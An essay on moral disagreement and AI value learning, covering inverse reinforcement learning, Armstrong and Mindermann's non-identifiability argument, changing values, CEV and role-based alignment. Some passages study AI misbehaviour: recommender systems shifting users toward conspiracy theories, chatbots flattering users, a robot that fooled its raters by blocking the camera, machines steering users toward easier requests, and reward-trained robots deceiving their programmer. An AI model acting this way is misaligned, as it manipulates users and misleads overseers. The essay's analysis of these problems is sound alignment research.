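Yudkowsky thinks that when people disagree about morality, at least one of them has usually made a mistake. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) he answers the philosopher Richard Chappell, who had objected to his theory of ethics. Chappell argued that if Bob's claim that abortion is wrong is about Bob's norms, and Sally's denial is about hers, they aren't disagreeing. Yudkowsky replies that Bob's morality is like a short computer program that takes a long time to run, so Bob can't simply read off its output and may be wrong about it. He might have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, or never have heard the best arguments. A religious upbringing that he now rejects might still be influencing him. If his morality and Sally's would give the same answer once they had corrected these errors, they are talking about the same thing, and one of them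 is wrong.

This depends on people having very similar underlying moralities, and Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* gives an evolutionary reason to think they do. A complex adaptation needs many genes that work together. If it needed six, and each were present independently in one person in ten, only one person in a million would have all six. Selection could hardly favour a combination so rare. Such adaptations have to evolve gradually, through the spread of genes that are useful alongside ones nearly everybody already has. Complex mental machinery should therefore be almost universal, like the eye.

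Yudkowsky says that a machine that wanted only paperclips and a machine that wanted only pencils would not be disagreeing, because they would mean different things by "should". He advises against seeing other people this way. On his account, even a psychopath shares our morality if, once fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about others.

The genetic argument is good evidence that people have the same moral machinery, but much weaker evidence that they would reach the same conclusions. Children everywhere are born able to learn a language, for example, but they grow up speaking thousands of different ones. Genes can also vary the strength of a response that everyone has, and the twin studies that Miller cites suggest that genetic differences affect what people value. One of Yudkowsky's readers wrote that he avoided steak because cows might feel pain and fear death,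 and asked whether facts about their brains could lead him and a steak-eater to agree. Another reader answered that he accepted those facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea. The second reader might change his mind after more thought, but the way complex adaptations evolve doesn't guarantee that he would.

Chappell worried instead about people who might be so unreasonable that no argument would ever move them. He wants to say that they can still be mistaken. Yudkowsky can say this only if a person's true morality can differ from anything that person could be brought to accept.

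In *Morality is Scary* (2021), the cryptographer Wei Dai argues that few people besides moral philosophers try to work out what their morality implies. He draws on *The Status Game*, in which the journalist Will Storr describes morality as a competition where people gain status by displaying whatever their group counts as virtue. In a later comment in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai says that the vast majority of people don't care about careful moral philosophy and are "playing status games with other focal points". Storr describes one such game on the island of Pohnpei, in Micronesia, where men competed for standing by growing enormous yams. Other groups have given status to people for denouncing their neighbours, and the denouncers often seem to have been sincere. If this is how most people come by their values, two groups could start with the same evolved desire for status and end up caring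 about almost entirely different things.

Dai is probably right that few people spend much time examining their values. But status can explain nearly any moral opinion if we can decide afterwards whose respect the person wants. If Ruth is strict, we can say that she wants respect as a guardian of tradition, and if Martin is lenient, that he wants to look merciful. To test the idea, we would have to say beforehand whose respect each of them wants, then see whether their opinions change when those people's do. The records of 60 societies also suggest limits to what groups will honour, since the coders found no society that generally treated neglecting one's family or betraying one's group as a virtue.

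Yudkowsky and Dai could both be partly right, since people might share the same moral machinery but seldom use it to examine their values. The two writers differ most over what would happen if Ruth and Martin had all the facts and plenty of time. Yudkowsky would expect them to agree about Peter eventually, unless their moralities really differ. If Dai's account fits them, they might use the extra facts and time to find better defences of whatever their friends admire.

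The executed-adaptation view doesn't settle this, but it gives reason to expect that Ruth can understand why Martin pities a man facing the council, and that Martin can understand her anger on behalf of the dead, because both have these responses. Each can therefore appeal to a response the other shares. But natural selection need not have given people a fixed way of weighing anger against pity, and if it didn't, the balance may depend on their upbringing or on what they happen to be thinking about.

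The council could find out more by agreeing on how to treat anyone who fished on the anniversary, and only then learning who did. This would remove the effect of Martin's loyalty to his cousin. It could also ask the families whether they mind. If Ruth and Martin still disagreed, they would probably differ in what they value or in how they learned to respond to broken rules. They could not settle which of them should give way by learning how anger and pity evolved.

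## What a machine can infer about values from human behaviour

An AI system meant to help people like Ruth and Martin would need to know what each of them values, and neither could write out a full list. Many researchers therefore favour value learning, in which the system infers people's values from what they do and say. The best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers give a program a reward, such as a point for winning at chess, and it learns by trial and error how to get more. In the inverse problem, the program starts with someone's behaviour and has to work out what reward that person is seeking.

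### Looking for the reward

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that the method describes a person's world as a set of situations, the actions open to her in each, and the chance that each action leads to each new situation. A reward function assigns a number to every action in every situation. The program tries a reward function, calculates how someone who wanted to maximise it would behave, and compares this with what the person did. It then adjusts the function until the predicted and observed behaviour match as closely as possible.

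Since nobody behaves perfectly, researchers usually assume that people tend to choose the better option but sometimes don't. A common way to write this is:

P(action) is proportional to e^(β × value of the action)

β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for her. Suppose someone returns 88 of every 100 wallets she finds. The formula implies that β times the difference in value between returning and keeping a wallet is about 2. If β is 1, she values returning a wallet by 2 more than keeping it. If she is more erratic and β is 0.5, the difference is 4. If β were −1, so that she tended to pick the worse option, she would value keeping wallets more. We can infer only the product from her choices, so we have to get β from somewhere else.

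A simpler program could copy her behaviour, but the copy would be no guide in situations she has never been in, whereas a reward function might be. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips on Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. It was reasonable in this case to assume that people were pursuing a goal, because travellers mostly want to reach a destination.

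Even a rational person's behaviour is compatible with more than one reward function. She would act the same if every reward were doubled, or if she were paid 5 whenever she entered a shop and charged 5 whenever she left, provided that she always left and didn't mind the delay. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that if we know how a rational person's world works and how much she discounts the future, her behaviour leaves open only adjustments of roughly this kind. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because the same behaviour is best under all of these reward functions.

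The assumption that there is a reward function at all matters more. The method doesn't test this assumption, because it will find a best-fitting reward function for anything that behaves, even Alexander's blue-shooting robot. It may also hide evidence that a person has no consistent objective. If someone condemns diverting the boxcar one day and approves of it another, the program can treat the difference as random, even if the order of the questions caused it.

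In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) relax the assumption that people already know how to get what they want. They consider an observer watching someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a new user of a film service. If we know only that she will eventually do almost as well as she could have, we can learn which option is best for her but not how much better it is than the others. If her mistakes follow the formula above and her estimates of her own rewards steadily improve, we can recover the rewards much more fully, because she will choose a slightly worse film more often than a much worse one. Both results assume that she has a true reward function that stays the same while she learns about it.

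### Many explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could infer about someone's values without assuming anything about how rational she is. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns her values into behaviour. Her planner includes her biases and bad habits as well as her skill. In symbols:

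planner(reward) = behaviour

We can observe a person's behaviour, but not her reward function (what she values) or her planner (how she turns those values into behaviour). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless. So unless we restrict which planners are possible, her behaviour is compatible with her valuing anything at all.

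More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the machine knows what the person would do in every possible situation. They compare their result to Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They also use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a machine could do in this position. Whatever it does, there is some reward function, consistent with the person's behaviour, by which its shortfall from the best outcome would be at least half the maximum possible.

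When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. They argue that the simplest combination of planner and reward need not be the right one.

### Three explanations of the returned wallet

Consider a finder who always returns wallets. At least three combinations of values and planning would lead her to do this:

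| Explanation | Her values | How she chooses | How a machine would serve her values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good planner who values honesty | Returning 1, keeping 0 | Takes the option with the highest number | By helping her return wallets |
| A perfectly bad planner who values dishonesty | Returning −1, keeping 0 | Takes the option with the lowest number | By helping her keep them |
| A bundle of reflexes with no values | Everything 0 | Returns wallets whatever the numbers are | Nothing it did would be better or worse for her |

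The second explanation can be extended to everything she does. If we reverse all her values and assume that she always picks the worst option for achieving them, we predict exactly the same behaviour as before. She eats lunch because she wants to starve, and she looks both ways before crossing the road because she wants to be hit by a lorry. The explanation sounds absurd because someone so bad at getting what she wanted would surely be in trouble elsewhere in her life, but once it covers her whole life, it no longer predicts that trouble.

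The second explanation is also about as simple as the first. A program that picks the lowest number is as short as one that picks the highest, and putting a minus sign in front of every value adds only a few symbols. We can't use such a small difference in length to determine whether someone loves honesty or hates it.

The third explanation is nearly as simple as any explanation could be. Any program that contains both her values and her planner can produce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces her behaviour alone. The third explanation is that shortest program plus a line setting all her values to zero.

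Hardly anyone would defend the second explanation, but the executed-adaptation view makes the third a serious hypothesis. On that view, people return wallets as a triggered response, without comparing outcomes. Its defenders can accept that people have some values, since someone might return wallets by reflex and still want a better job. But they believe roughly what the explanation without values says about moral behaviour.

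A finder who hears that the owner has moved will ask for the new address, which a short list of reflexes would not lead her to do. But Armstrong and Mindermann allow the list to be any length, so it can include "if the owner has moved, ask where" and an entry for every other situation she could be in. To rule out the long list, we have to assume that someone who keeps reaching the same result by new means probably wants that result. The test for telling goals from responses relies on this assumption, which is reasonable but does not come from her behaviour.

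### How far simplicity can help

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct explanation of a person is more complicated than the three simple ones, because it has to identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. When students offered more for a keyboard after writing down a high number, a correct account of their values would have to specify how much of each offer was due to the number and how much to wanting a keyboard. An account based on reflexes only has to reproduce the offer. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine can't just ask people what counts as irrational, because they disagree and sometimes change their minds.

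This part of their argument is informal, as they acknowledge, and it is weaker than the rest. A similar argument would seem to show that simplicity can't help physicists. We could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that lists everything that happens, and this law would be hardly longer than the shortest program that produces the same history. Yet most people think physicists are right to prefer simple laws. An explanation of behaviour can also contain more information than the behaviour itself without being longer than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. If the brain represents goals and searches for ways to reach them, the shortest program might do so too, and we could then read the person's values off it.

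The objection succeeds only if a brain contains one part that holds its values and another that pursues them. We have much less reason to expect this than most physicists have to expect that the universe's laws are separate from its starting conditions. If moral responses are executed adaptations, the shortest program for producing them may have no part that corresponds to valuing honesty. On the learning account, it might have thousands of parts that each contribute a little to both valuing and choosing. So simplicity may help us find a person's values if they are separate from the way she pursues them, but we can't use it to show that they are, and it doesn't solve the problem of the minus sign.

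### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

In a less technical essay, Armstrong writes that "Humans have no values… nor do any agent" unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality. Some readers thought the necessary assumptions were obvious. One gave the example of picking up a knife in his kitchen. He could have made a sandwich or stabbed himself, and he made a sandwich, so we can reject any theory on which he wanted to stab himself. He thought many such examples would eliminate most of the harmful theories. Armstrong replied that each example rules out some reward functions, but that a vast number of wrong ones simpler than the right one would remain. By the time we had excluded them all, we would practically have written out the man's values by hand.

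The reader has a point, since a machine that knew people generally don't want to stab themselves would be much safer than one that didn't. But his example works only because we assume he isn't perfectly bad at getting what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", and they don't think needing them is a reason to give up. People often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Researchers might be able to identify these assumptions and build them into machines.

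Studies from 2026 have found the same need in other kinds of data. Companies often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that such comparisons can't distinguish what people value from how much attention they paid and which option they would have picked by default. It relates them as follows:

log odds of choosing A over B = attention × (value of A − value of B) + default

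If people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, the log odds are about 1. They may value A by 1 more than B, with attention of 1 and no default. Or they may value B by 1 more, with the same attention but a default of 2 in favour of A, perhaps because it came first. Or they may have attention of 0 and a default of 1, in which case their values make no difference to the choice, as with the finder who acts by reflex. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is true.

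*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that records of a person's life may not be enough to determine what that person wants. Suppose two people would leave the same records but want different things. A program that has only the records will give the same answer about both, or choose between answers with the same probabilities, so it will be wrong about at least one of them at least half the time. A longer record of the same kind wouldn't help. The proof doesn't rule out learning people's preferences from other sources.

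Another source of evidence about values is the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and stays in against Bob. She may want his money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that he has an even better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move. If we could see that Alice's decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards, and knowing every step of a process doesn't always tell us what it is for. Armstrong imagines a machine that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, and then presses another. We know its whole program, but we can't say whether the switch frees it to do what it wants, prevents it from doing so, or changes what it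 wants.

Sarma and Hay (2016) suggest in *Mammalian Value Systems* that a machine should begin with a rough model of the emotions that human beings share with other mammals, such as attachment, anger and playfulness, and then refine it by observing people. They think this would let the machine learn from fewer examples and so make fewer harmful mistakes. It would help to exclude the perfectly bad planner, because a mammal is very unlikely to want to starve. It would help less with the reflexes, because evidence that people inherit anger at cheats doesn't show that they value punishing cheats. As Armstrong and Mindermann also point out, we can't assume that people want whatever their emotions evolved to achieve.

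### Inferring some values from others

The most direct reply on behalf of value learning is de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). De Font-Reaulx is confident that a cousin of the French president would not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, although he has never met the cousin or seen him with a scorpion. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health. He thinks machines could make the same kind of inference, because people's values are linked by their beliefs about what causes what.

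His formula for the value of an outcome is:

value of an outcome = its intrinsic value + the difference it makes to other things the person values

In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. If flu is worth −10 to her, and she thinks vaccination would cut her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, being vaccinated is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. If she thinks she is already immune, it is worth nothing. A machine with an accurate model of her beliefs about flu and vaccines could predict her attitude to a new vaccine before she had heard of it. De Font-Reaulx complains that inverse reinforcement learning misses this. A machine using it might infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and would then have no basis for inferring that she minds flu.

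The formula also describes the finder better. If she thinks returning the wallet will raise the owner's chance of paying his rent from 0.5 to 0.9, and his paying it is worth 10 to her, then returning the wallet is worth 4. If the owner were a millionaire, returning it would barely change that chance, so the value would be close to 0. A machine could therefore compare her behaviour in the two cases to distinguish concern for the owner from a rule against keeping other people's property, if it could assume she was acting on her values.

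De Font-Reaulx mainly asks how a machine that has correctly learned some of a person's values could work out the rest, which is a different problem from Armstrong and Mindermann's. He recognises that the same behaviour can come from different values, and suggests using prior information to reduce the uncertainty. For instance, if we know that Ben hates anchovies, we can guess that he picked up a tin of them by mistake. That only helps if we already know something about Ben's values. If we reverse the sign of every intrinsic value in the formula, all the other values reverse too and the links between them stay the same, so the values of a perfectly bad planner who valued dishonesty would fit together just as well as an honest woman's.

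The argument also assumes that there are fundamental values that the links lead back to. The formula contains a term for intrinsic value but doesn't specify which things have it. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health and can't say why he hates pain, and he takes the brain to have a basic capacity for evaluating experiences as good or bad. This leaves open whether honesty is a fundamental value, a means to something else or a response that doesn't depend on the person's values. If people learn to value acts directly, as Cushman thinks, then beliefs about causes will not explain their aversion to pushing a man in front of a boxcar. A machine that relied on such beliefs would predict that they would push him to save five people, which would be wrong for most people.

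De Font-Reaulx's account works best when a person is plainly pursuing something. On his account, a machine could plausibly learn that nearly everyone would hate an unprecedented catastrophe, because it would destroy so much that they care about. The account will probably do worse with moral judgements of harmless acts. He also leaves open what a machine should do when someone's beliefs are false. A man might want to smoke only because he thinks it barely affects his health, and the machine would have to decide whether to bring him cigarettes.

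### Values that change, and systems that change them

In all these cases the machine only observes people, but once they start using it, it may also change what they value. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) represent this by making a person's reward function depend on their "cognitive state", which includes their beliefs and emotions and which the AI's actions can change.

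In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He doesn't want to see them, but seeing them would make him a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original values, and each later one is worth +100 by his new values. If the system adds up how satisfied Bob is at each moment, converting him gives a positive total by the third exposure. The researchers think systems that recommend videos or articles have a similar incentive, because their designers typically measure success by clicks, and people click according to what they want at the time.

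Going by Bob's original values would prevent this, but it creates other problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, it will try to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Derek longs to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable. Judging by the values a person ends up with is no better, because the system can then do anything to him as long as he approves afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it, and that it may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

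They compare eight such standards and find a serious fault in each. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to plan a long campaign of persuasion, but it will still offer clickbait, which gets a click now and reduces trust later. A system could use the values that Bob would have developed without it, but then it could not help him improve on them, and might still influence him in ways he would not want. It could also act only when every version of Bob would prefer the result to its doing nothing. This rule protects every version, but in the conspiracy example it would prevent the system from acting at all. Any standard that treats one version of Bob as the real one requires somebody to choose that version.

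We can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is desirable. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make it seem so. If Bob were a reluctant pupil who came to love mathematics, most of us would be glad that his teacher had not acted on his original values.

These are toy examples, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every reward function Bob could have and what would lead him from one to another. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since a real system would face the same choice after having to learn all this. Their model still gives Bob a definite reward function at each moment, which fits the learning account fairly well, since that account says values change with experience. If Byrnes is right about Approval Reward, a chatbot that someone admires could change his values just by seeming pleased with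 him. Influence could also be much less deliberate. If judging one case first changes how philosophers judge the next, a system that asks people about their values will affect their answers by the order of its questions.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine overrides a person's values, instead of serving them, if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves those values badly, for example by showing her manipulative advertisements. But we can apply this definition only if we already know what she values. Suppose a machine concluded that the finder of a lost wallet is a perfectly bad planner who values dishonesty. It would then count every wallet she returned as a failure by her own values, and persuading her to keep one as helping her.

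## What AI could be aligned to if people have no fixed values

People who build AI systems have to give them some target, whether or not anyone has worked out what people really value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, selected from 576 that cited four influential ones. Most of the 94 did not define values and relied instead on preferences, such as which of two chatbot answers a person picks. Many used language models in place of human judges. The four influential papers are mostly about training AI systems on people's preferences, so papers that cite them were likely to rely on preferences too.

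If people had utility functions, relying on their preferences would do little harm, because each preference would be evidence about the function behind it. If people have no such functions, somebody has to decide what a machine should do when a person's responses conflict, and the proposed targets differ most on that decision.

### What people would want on reflection

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should aim at humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster and were "more the people we wished we were". The system would predict what idealised versions of everyone would want, and act on the wishes they shared. This treats human values as whatever people would endorse after reflection. For example, the system would predict what Ruth and Martin would think about fining Peter if they knew how the bereaved families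 felt and had heard every argument. If both would oppose the fine, the system would act on that shared wish, even though Ruth wants the fine today. If they would still disagree, the system would act on neither wish.

Aligning AI to what people would want after reflection works only if different ways of reflecting lead to much the same conclusions. Suppose a woman hates the thought of pushing a man in front of a boxcar to save others, and also wants as few people as possible to die. If she thinks about pushing first, she may decide that nobody should use a person as a means, and then also reject diverting the boxcar toward a smaller group. If she thinks about diverting it first, she may decide that numbers matter most, and then accept pushing. Either way, she ends up consistent and fully informed. If she had a fixed objective, she would reach the same conclusion in either order, but if she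 has only the two responses, neither conclusion is more hers than the other.

We don't know how often this would happen. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, the order of the cases changed how some people compared pushing with diverting, but most may have had settled views. A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal could have the system try many routes and keep only what people would conclude on all of them. The system would probably keep the objection to killing everyone and drop most verdicts about boxcars. But somebody would still have to decide which routes count as reflection and which as brainwashing.

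The system would also influence what people want while trying to find out. A man who always wants to wear the latest fashion has to keep replacing his clothes, but if he also edits the fashion magazines, he can make the clothes he already owns fashionable. A system whose goal is to satisfy human values, whatever those turn out to be, could similarly steer people towards values that are easy to satisfy.

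Designers could tell an AI system to use the values people had just before such systems arrived. But those people would have had few informed opinions about, say, copying a human mind onto a computer, and their descendants might need some. The system could instead use the values people would have if no machine had influenced them. But everyone grows up under some influence, so there is no neutral upbringing to use as a baseline. Averaging people's values over several decades would only slow the drift. Carroll and colleagues found similar faults in their standards for a single person whose values change, and the problem is no easier for a whole society.

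### Evolution as a guide

Roger Dearnaley, in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, thinks Yudkowsky's definition is too vague to stake humanity's survival on. He would have AI systems study human values as biologists study other traits. He defines our values as our evolved adaptations about which outcomes to prefer. These include liking flowers and mild weather, as well as the compromises that let people live in groups, such as leaving other people's money in the bank. He offers this definition as a starting point for research, and admits that evolutionary psychology can't yet describe these values in detail and that many of its hypotheses are plausible but hard to test.

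Dearnaley accepts that such values don't amount to a utility function. He thinks people's shared moral intuitions give only a rough partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: the council fines Peter, the council lets him off, or everyone in the world dies. Nearly everyone would rank the third last, but shared intuitions may not rank the first two. Two machines could then both fit human values even though one would help Ruth and the other would help Martin. For example, one machine could give the fine a utility of 1, letting him off 0.9 and everyone's death 0, while the other swaps the first two numbers.

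This fits well with the evidence that people approve of the same broad kinds of conduct but weigh them differently. Even a partial ordering may be too tidy, because people may rank two outcomes one way today and the other way tomorrow. A partial ordering also doesn't settle what the machine should do about Peter. Dearnaley treats this gap as freedom for designers and expects societies in different circumstances to use it differently. One of his readers objected that people divide about evenly over the values that matter most for politics, which are those a society can't satisfy separately for each person. If so, the partial ordering may fail to rank the very options that a government would want help choosing between.

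Evolutionary theory also explains when values become maladaptive. People's responses suited hunter-gatherers in Africa and suit modern cities less well, so the taste for sugar now gives people diabetes. Dearnaley considers whether AI systems should respect this taste, respect the tastes people would have if they had evolved for their present surroundings, or invent better weight-loss drugs. He concedes that evolutionary psychology can't settle the question. For values that are seriously maladaptive and have no easy fix, he falls back on asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Another reader concluded that he had extended Yudkowsky's proposal instead of replacing it, and he largely agreed.

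### Whether "maladaptive" is a criticism

The fact that a response is maladaptive may not be a reason to discount it, because people are glad to have some responses that reduce their reproduction. Many people want one child or none, and some adopt children who are not related to them. Someone who returns a lost wallet to an owner whose help she will probably never need gives up the money in it. Unless others hear of it and think better of her, her honesty is maladaptive in the same sense as a sweet tooth. An AI that discounted every maladaptive response would advise her to keep the money.

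We discount the taste for sugar because we don't want diabetes, and we would have that reason even if people with diabetes had more children than everyone else. An evolutionary explanation can therefore help us find responses that people may want to overrule, but whether they should overrule them depends on what else they want.

Dearnaley's own use of the word supports this. He argues that it is maladaptive to give AI systems moral weight, meaning to count their interests for their own sake. People evolved a sense of fairness for dealing with other evolved creatures, which look after their own interests, whereas engineers could build machines that want nothing for themselves. He adds that treating powerful machines as equals could lead to human extinction, and calls this practical advice, not a moral claim. But his argument is persuasive only because of the danger of extinction. A reader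 replied that any sentient being's suffering matters to him, regardless of evolution, and suggested putting such machines safely into storage until people can treat them well. Dearnaley cannot easily dismiss this concern as a mistake, since he set out to learn what people value and the reader values the welfare of all sentient beings.

Another objection is that people evolved to favour their own group, so a machine that took its values from evolution might learn tribalism. Dearnaley answers that in a world with nuclear weapons it makes sense to treat the whole species as one tribe. That does make sense, but the reason is again that we don't want a nuclear war.

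### Values as a way of modelling people

Charlie Steiner thinks designers should stop looking for people's true values. His essay *Goodhart* concludes a series on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people try hard to maximise it. A school that teaches only the hundred questions on a test will raise its scores while its pupils learn less. A powerful machine with a slightly wrong version of our values might pursue it so far that the small error became disastrous. This makes value learning look hopeless, because the machine would have to learn our values exactly.

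Steiner replies that the target doesn't exist. Human beings are physical systems, and more than one account of what a person wants may fit her equally well. On one account, a smoker who keeps trying to quit wants cigarettes and doesn't mean her resolutions. On another, she wants to quit and her cravings get in the way. Steiner would have the machine learn how she wants others to model her, rather than assume that one of these accounts must be true. She would presumably choose the second.

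The method is circular, as Steiner acknowledges, because the machine needs some model of her before it can learn this. The circularity may be harmless if most sensible starting models lead to similar answers. But a machine that started by assuming she was perfectly bad at getting what she wanted would interpret her request as meaning the opposite. Designers have to use their own judgement to rule out such models, and Steiner thinks they may do so without any deep justification.

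When acceptable models of people conflict, Steiner's main advice is to avoid situations that bring out the conflict. The two accounts of the smoker agree about nearly everything in her ordinary life. They might disagree sharply about whether to give her a drug that would rewrite all her desires, and Steiner would take this as a reason not to offer it. He doubts that some wonderful future can be found only in situations where the models disagree, and thinks the whole idea of human preferences breaks down there.

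One reader pointed out that the future always differs from the past, especially if machines are inventing new technology, so a machine can't avoid every unfamiliar situation. It would have to distinguish harmless novelty from situations in which what people want no longer makes sense. Asking people to approve its actions would help only as long as they understood those actions. Steiner describes an experiment in which people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball by judging what they saw it do. The robot instead put its hand between the ball and the camera, which fooled them. He lists several such problems as unsolved and does not claim to have solved alignment.

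### Standards for a role

A good solicitor can serve her clients without a theory of their terminal values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think AI systems could work similarly. They argue that preferences are a poor target because they come from people's values and reasons, change over time, and are often incomplete. They think each system should instead meet standards for its role that everyone with a stake in that role agrees on. For example, a general-purpose chatbot should aim to be a good assistant.

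They believe companies already do something like this but describe it as satisfying preferences. When people rate a chatbot's answers for training, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not how much they would enjoy receiving it. Their ratings are evidence about what counts as a helpful answer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. If she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options and leaves the decision to her. It lets her values develop without manipulating her, and it refuses to help her harm others. If Martin asked such an assistant about the fine, it could find out whether more people fished after earlier offenders went unpunished, but it would not choose for him. If Ruth lost her temper and asked for help spreading lies about Peter, it would refuse.

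An assistant could do all this whether Ruth's anger expressed a terminal value, an evolved response or something her parents taught her, which is a considerable advantage. But a good assistant should still allow acceptable changes in a person's values and avoid causing unacceptable ones, and nobody has a reliable way to tell the two kinds apart. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and think society will have to work out the standards together.

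Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss how to stop a machine from manipulating people into giving it easier work. Suppose a machine gets 1 point for each simple request it satisfies and 0.2 for each difficult one. If it adds up points over time, it has an incentive to persuade its users to make simple requests. They suggest a machine that ranks outcomes only against others that follow the same sequence of requests. It would try to do each task well but have no incentive to influence which tasks it got. They say it is unclear how to build this into large systems.

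For machines that serve many people, researchers have often proposed adding up everyone's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi gave a mathematical argument for this in 1955. Suppose that each person meets the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, that they all share the same beliefs, and that the machine meets the conditions too and prefers whatever everybody prefers. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

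U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + ... + wₙUₙ

If fining Peter is worth 1 to Ruth and −2 to Martin, equal weights give a total of −1, and the machine opposes the fine. But the unit of each utility function is arbitrary. If we multiply all of Ruth's utilities by 3, they still describe the same preferences, but the total becomes 3 − 2 = 1 and the machine supports the fine. So somebody has to decide how her scale compares with Martin's, because the theorem doesn't specify it. The theorem also doesn't apply to people whose judgements are too inconsistent for a utility function to describe.

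Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather look for rules that people with different values can all accept. For instance, copyright holders might get a veto over a chatbot that reproduces their stories, even if most users would enjoy reading them. People may find it easier to agree on such a rule than on what is valuable. Ruth and Martin could both accept that the council's assistant should stay out of the vote, although they will never agree about the fine. But how good an agreement is depends on who makes it. A village could agree that its assistant should help hunt down anyone who breaks a taboo, unless those likely to break it also had a say.

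### Leaving hard choices to people

In a draft paper, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) argues that AI designers wrongly assume that one option must be better than another, worse, or exactly as good. Suppose a woman can't say whether she would have a better life as a nurse or as a carpenter. If the two lives were exactly equal in value, an extra £50 a year for nurses should settle the matter, but it usually doesn't. Chang concludes that the careers are on a par, meaning that they are comparable and roughly in the same league, but each is better in different ways. This would explain why some choices stay hard even for a well-informed person.

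A machine of the kind Chang proposes would identify such cases and refer them to people. In her example, hiring software finds that one candidate is more productive while another is more creative and works better in a team, so it reports that they are on a par. If the hiring committee then commits itself to productivity, the software raises the weight of productivity just enough to put the first candidate ahead, and uses the new weight for later applicants too. The weights stay the same if the committee picks someone without taking a stand on what matters more.

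Chang argues that a prediction can't replace the committee's decision, even if the prediction is always right. She thinks committing to something can give it a value it didn't have before. Until the committee has made that commitment, software that used the predicted weights would rank applicants by a value the firm doesn't yet hold, and would treat later choices as easy when the committee would still find them hard. This is an objection to Yudkowsky's proposal, which relies on predicting what people would decide.

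Chang's view fits the evidence that people often construct their answers when asked, because there may be no answer to predict before then. But the same evidence makes commitments less impressive. If the committee favoured productivity only because it read the more productive candidate's application first, it is hard to see how its choice could make productivity more valuable. Designers could reduce the problem by varying the order of the options in hard choices and recording a commitment only if people make it each time.

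The machine also has to identify which choices are hard, which requires information about what matters in them. Chang wants people to supply their considered value judgements directly, instead of a measurable substitute. She cites hiring software at Amazon that favored applicants resembling people the company had hired before. Most of those were men, and the software marked down applications that mentioned women's clubs. Training a machine on value judgements would avoid that mistake, but it would also learn from their inconsistencies.

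### Whether AI systems share human responses

An AI may know what a good assistant would do and still not care about doing it. People often follow rules when nobody is watching, and Byrnes thinks this is largely because of Approval Reward, which makes them feel good when they imagine someone they admire approving of them. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that AI systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning will have nothing like Approval Reward unless programmers build it in.

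Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to want her to notice it following rules, and to be ready to deceive her, rather than to become proud of following them. This is because the button responds only to what she sees, whereas Approval Reward responds to a person's own thoughts, so people can enjoy being honest even if nobody ever finds out.

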